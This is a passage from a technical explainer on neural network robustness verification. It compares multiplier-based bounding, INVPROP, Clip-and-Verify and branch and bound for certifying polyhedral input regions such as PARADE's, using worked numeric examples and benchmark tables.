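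For an upper bound, the verifier subtracts the terms instead. In the running example, the polyhedron is the unit square with x1 + x2 ≤ 1.4, and the neuron satisfies

z ≤ x1 + x2 − 1 − β(x1 + x2 − 1.4) = (1 − β)(x1 + x2) − 1 + 1.4β.

With β = 0, the bound is 1, the largest value over the square without the inequality. It falls to 0.7 at β = 0.5 and to 0.4 at β = 1, where the input terms cancel and the bound equals the LP optimum. At β = 1.5 the bound rises to 1.1, which is still valid but useless because it is looser than the bound at β = 0. The β terms that PREMAP adds for split neurons are multipliers of the same kind.

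The verifier has to apply the inequality when it bounds the neuron as well as when it bounds the margin. On the unit square, the margin's bound is 0.5 − 0.5(x1 + x2), and the inequality raises its minimum only from −0.5 to −0.2. Using the inequality to lower the upper limit on z to 0.4 tightens the relaxation and gives a margin of at least 0.1, so the proof succeeds. In a deep network, the verifier therefore has to bound many neurons under the same inequalities.

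This computation suits a GPU because it applies the same multiplications and sums to every neuron, so the GPU can process thousands of neurons in one step. In the simplex method, which many LP solvers use, each step depends on the one before. The search for good multipliers can also stop at any time, though stopping early gives a looser bound.

### Working backwards from the outputs

In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023), Kotha, Brix and colleagues used multipliers for constraints on the network's outputs. Their algorithm, INVPROP, encloses the preimage, the set of all inputs that lead to the stated outputs, in an intersection of half-spaces. It adjusts the multipliers and the slopes of the ReLUs' lower lines by gradient ascent.

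INVPROP goes through the layers repeatedly because an output constraint can tighten the bounds on earlier neurons, and the tighter bounds then make the constraint more informative. In the running example, consider the inputs that are not adversarial, where r ≥ 0.5. On the unit square r ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2), so these inputs satisfy x1 + x2 ≥ 1. This means z is never negative, so the neuron is decided and r equals x1 + x2 − 1. In the second round, the same constraint gives x1 + x2 ≥ 1.5, which is the true boundary.

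Every point in the square below that line must be adversarial. The polyhedral envelope of 2019 corresponds only to the first round. Kotha and colleagues didn't build adversarial regions with INVPROP, but with several rival classes, one such half-space per rival would define a certified polyhedron in the same way.

In a control task with two inputs, INVPROP enclosed the states that lead to a collision up to ten steps later. It took 18 seconds, and its regions had 1.46 times the volume of the true preimage. ReBreach-LP, an earlier method that uses an LP solver, took 43 seconds, and its regions had 4,021 times the volume of the true preimage. For a drone model with six inputs, INVPROP's region had a volume of 0.0000249, compared with 0.064 for ReBreach-LP. These figures differ by a factor of about 2,570, although the paper's text gives 257.

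In another test, on a small network that detects unfamiliar inputs, an exact solver took 26 minutes to compute an enclosure with 1.47 times the preimage's volume. INVPROP took 4 seconds, but its relaxation loosened the enclosure to 4.39 times the preimage's volume. With the input region split into four quadrants, INVPROP took 12 seconds and the ratio fell to 1.14. The union of the four pieces fit more tightly than the exact solver's enclosure because that enclosure had to be convex and the preimage is not.

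INVPROP also helps with ordinary robustness proofs, since a verifier can consider only inputs that would be misclassified. On four MNIST networks with 50 images each, α,β-CROWN verified 149 cases alone and 154 with INVPROP. DeepSRGR, which uses the same kind of constraint with an LP solver, verified 133. It averaged between 781 and 8,960 seconds per case, compared with 1 to 9 seconds for α,β-CROWN with INVPROP, but the DeepSRGR figures come from an earlier paper, so the hardware probably differed. On a version of the YOLO object detector with 167,000 neurons, INVPROP raised the number of verified cases from 48 to 54 out of the 116 that were not immediately easy.

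Refining every layer this way takes time that grows with the square of the network's depth, so Kotha and colleagues refined only the last two hidden layers for YOLO.

### Exact for one inequality, approximate for several

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives a faster way to choose the multipliers when the constraints are linear in the inputs. With one inequality, the dual bound is a piecewise linear function of a single multiplier β, and its slope changes only where the coefficient of some input, a_j + β·g_j, passes through zero. The algorithm sorts these values of β and picks the one where the bound stops improving. This gives the exact LP optimum in O(n log n) time for n inputs.

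The procedure is equivalent to packing a knapsack greedily. In the two-neuron example, z1 = x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1 is bounded over the unit square with x1 + x2 ≤ 1.6. Increasing x1 by 1 raises z1 by 1, while increasing x2 by 1 raises it by only 0.5, so x1 is set to its upper limit of 1 first and x2 gets the remaining 0.6. The maximum of z1 is 1 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.3, and the inequality's multiplier is 0.5.

With several inequalities, the algorithm optimises one multiplier at a time and keeps the others fixed. This method, called coordinate ascent, can get stuck. Suppose the verifier wants the largest value of x1 + x2 on the unit square, under the two ReLU planes from the same example:

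x1 + 0.5·x2 ≤ 1.2,  0.5·x1 + x2 ≤ 1.2.

The true maximum is 1.6, at (0.8, 0.8), and setting both multipliers to 2/3 proves it. Coordinate ascent first raises one multiplier to 1, which lowers the bound from 2 to 1.7. Changing either multiplier alone then makes the bound worse, so further passes do not help. As a result, the margin's bound, 0.5 − 0.25(x1 + x2), has a proven minimum of 0.075 instead of 0.1. The proof still succeeds, but it could fail for a region with a smaller margin.

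The order of the inequalities also affects the bound. If the polyhedron also has the margin plane x1 + x2 ≤ 1.6 and the algorithm handles it first, it finds the exact answer at once. Zhou and colleagues start with the planes nearest the centre of the box, which in this example are the ReLU planes, so their order would give a bound of 1.7. In their test, ordering the planes improved about 4% of the bounds. The median improvement among those was only 0.03%, although a few were very large.

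They compared the algorithm with two LP solvers, Gurobi and PDLP, on one hard problem from ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. Gurobi is the commercial solver that PARADE uses, and PDLP is a solver from Google that can run on GPUs.

| Method | Time | Mean error of the bound | Runs without a valid bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, 1 iteration | 2.08 s | 0.401 | 0% |
| Gurobi, 10 iterations | 2.47 s | 0.0007 | 0% |
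| Gurobi, to the end | 2.50 s | 0 | 0% |
| PDLP, 1 iteration | 2.23 s | about 0 | 81% |
| PDLP, 20 iterations | 6.02 s | about 0 | 38% |
| Coordinate ascent | 0.0028 s | 0.00085 | 0% |

Limiting Gurobi to a few iterations saves little time because most of the time goes into preparing the problem. PDLP is accurate when it finishes, but if it stops early it often returns no valid bound.

The paper's main text gives these times per round, which makes more sense if each round solves a large batch of problems. The table gives them per call, averaged over 30 million calls. That can't be right, because 30 million calls at 0.0028 seconds each would take 23 hours, and the whole proof took about 7 seconds.

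### Would this speed up PARADE?

The ratio of almost 900 may not hold for PARADE. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, whereas PARADE's polyhedra have 784 or 3,072 dimensions and can have thousands of slanted faces. In the earlier example with 1,000 undecided neurons, coordinate ascent would solve about four million one-inequality problems on the second pass. For an MNIST image, each problem requires sorting 784 numbers. A GPU could probably do this in seconds, but the error after one pass might be larger than in the ACAS Xu test.

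PARADE's planes should make many of these bounds easy to compute. The bias adjustment places each first-layer neuron's "off" plane so that the neuron cannot exceed its highest value on the certified box U. A multiplier of 1 on that plane cancels all the inputs and gives exactly this limit, with no search. In the two-neuron example, the plane x1 + 0.5·x2 ≤ 1.2 gives z1 ≤ 0.2. The "on" plane gives the lower limit in the same way. By the layer-by-layer argument for PARADE, the same holds for deeper neurons in later passes, once the layers before them have the same ranges as on U. PARADE could therefore try each neuron's own plane first and use a solver only if the resulting proof failed.

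Zhou and colleagues also describe a faster method, relaxed clipping, which replaces the polyhedron with the tightest box around it. For one inequality, a closed-form expression gives this box in very little time. The verifier then recomputes the minimum of each neuron's existing linear bound over the smaller box. On one network, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for repeating the back-substitution.

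Relaxed clipping would often not help with PARADE's polyhedra. The tightest box around the running example's polyhedron is the whole unit square, because either input can still reach 1, so the limit on z stays at 1 and the proof fails. Zhou and colleagues also note that relaxed clipping can become less effective with many inputs. Their more precise method, complete clipping, keeps the slanted faces and uses the multipliers.

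### Checking both signs or fixing one

INVPROP and Clip-and-Verify are both part of α,β-CROWN, where branch and bound supplies many of the linear constraints. When this verifier splits a neuron, it checks the region with the neuron on and with it off. It certifies the region only if both proofs succeed, so the certificate covers every input in the region. A method that builds a region by fixing the neuron's sign keeps only one of the two cases, even if all the inputs it discards are adversarial.

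On the polyhedron with an area of 0.82, for example, branch and bound proves a margin of 0.5 where the neuron is off and 0.1 where it is on, so it certifies the whole polyhedron. Fixing the neuron as off leaves only the triangle with an area of 0.5.

The two uses also need different planes for deeper neurons. A region builder has to guarantee the neuron's sign, so it requires g(x) ≥ 0 when the neuron is on and G(x) ≤ 0 when it is off, where g and G are the neuron's lower and upper linear bounds. Branch and bound only requires G(x) ≥ 0 for the on case and g(x) ≤ 0 for the off case, so each case contains every point where the neuron has that sign, and possibly others.

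In the earlier example with inputs p and q, the verifier's two cases overlap on the strip that the builder's two pieces leave out. The overlap reduces precision somewhat, but the verification remains sound because the case that matches each point's true sign covers that point.

PARADE's ReLU planes are less drastic than fixing a sign, since the bias adjustment keeps them from cutting into U, but they still remove adversarial inputs. In the two-neuron example, PARADE could not certify the polyhedron with an area of 0.92, so it cut the area to 0.88. Branch and bound can certify the original polyhedron with three cases: the first neuron off, the first on and the second off, and both on. The smallest margins in these cases are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.1.

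Splitting can double the number of cases with every undecided neuron. Complete clipping reduces this number because a constraint from one split can decide other neurons. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, two neurons receive x1 − 7·x2 + 6 and 5·x1 − x2 − 7, with x1 between −1 and 2 and x2 between −2 and 1. In the case where the first neuron is off, the upper limit of the second neuron's input falls from 5 to −3, so the second is also off and needs no split.

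The table shows the effect on three sets of competition problems, where the verifier split input ranges instead of neurons. The constraints came from linear bounds on the margins, which mark the part of each box still to be proven.

| Problems | Subproblems: no clipping | Relaxed | Complete | Time: no clipping | Relaxed | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of controllers (lsnc) | 142 million | 92 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 99 s | 84 s |
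| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 7.2 million | 3.1 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 151 s | 169 s |
| Computer systems (nn4sys) | 4.4 million | 2.7 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 1,194 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always needed the fewest subproblems, but on the last set it took more than twice as long as relaxed clipping. The times without clipping appear to come from the 2024 competition, so they are less comparable than the subproblem counts.

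Refining every neuron can also take more time than it saves. On one CIFAR-10 network, it cut the average number of subproblems from 6,109 to 1,882 but increased the time from 4.2 to 8.2 seconds. Refining only the 20 most influential neurons per layer took 4.2 seconds and verified two more images than using no refinement. But on the hardest control problem, complete clipping finished in 29 hours, while relaxed clipping and the version without clipping both reached the three-day limit.

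### Keeping the box and improving the verifier

The extra computing time could instead be used for a tighter proof on a box. Branch and bound can certify boxes on which DeepPoly fails, and it needs no slanted input constraints at the start. PARADE's box stage would need a small change, because branch and bound produces a separate linear bound for each unresolved case. The LP that shrinks the box could include all of these bounds, since each adds one linear constraint on the new limits.

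A better verifier can only remove the loss caused by the relaxation. In the running example, the relaxation causes no loss for boxes, so even a perfect verifier could not find a box as large as the polyhedron. If the relaxation fails well before the box touches the boundary, a tighter verifier may enlarge the certified region more than slanted faces would.

On large networks, the relaxation still loses precision even with the best tools. For one CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, Zhou and colleagues' strongest combination certified the budget box for 51.5% of images, compared with 47% for an earlier version of the verifier. The upper bound on the share that could be certified was 65%, so 13.5% of images remained unresolved. Successful proofs took about 8 seconds on average, and PARADE would have to run the verifier again after every change to the box.

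### What current tools accept

A verifier can use linear constraints inside a proof without accepting a polyhedron as its input region. The documentation of auto_LiRPA, the library that computes α,β-CROWN's bounds, lists support for constraints from split neurons, cutting planes and output constraints. Zhou and colleagues' formulas start from a box and add linear constraints to it, and a PARADE polyhedron can be described the same way.

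Some tools accept polytopes as input. Intelligent Control Lab's *Input-Output Specification*, a page about a separate verifier written in Julia, lists polytopes given by their faces as input sets for the verifier's CROWN-type methods. But a tool that accepts a polytope may not use its slanted faces when it bounds neurons. *DRIP* (2022), a method by Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei for control systems, has two variants. One computes the polytope's corners and bounds the network from those, which avoids LPs because a linear function over a polytope has its minimum at a corner. The other runs CROWN on the box around the polytope, so it loses the slanted faces at that step. Computing the corners is practical with a few inputs, but half of the 784-dimensional cube has more than 10^235 of them.

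A verifier that accepts only boxes can still check a polyhedron if the user moves the polyhedron's inequalities into the property to be proved. To show that the margin is positive wherever x1 + x2 ≤ 1.4 in the unit square, the verifier proves that every point of the square either has a positive margin or violates the inequality. The network passes x1 + x2 through as an extra output, so the inequality becomes a condition on the outputs. To prove this efficiently, the verifier should still use the inequality to tighten the neurons' bounds, as INVPROP does with output constraints.

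The neural network verification competitions give little evidence about polyhedral regions, because their robustness problems typically use boxes. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part and that the competition had 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks in a shared specification language. The language's developers announced the release of its second version on the mailing list vnn-list in December 2025.

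No published study appears to have repeated PARADE's comparison of boxes and polyhedra with these newer tools. Kotha and colleagues cite PARADE but did not test it, and Zhou and colleagues do not cite it. PARADE's published times all come from using Gurobi and a 16-core CPU, so they may overstate how much longer a polyhedron would take than a box today.
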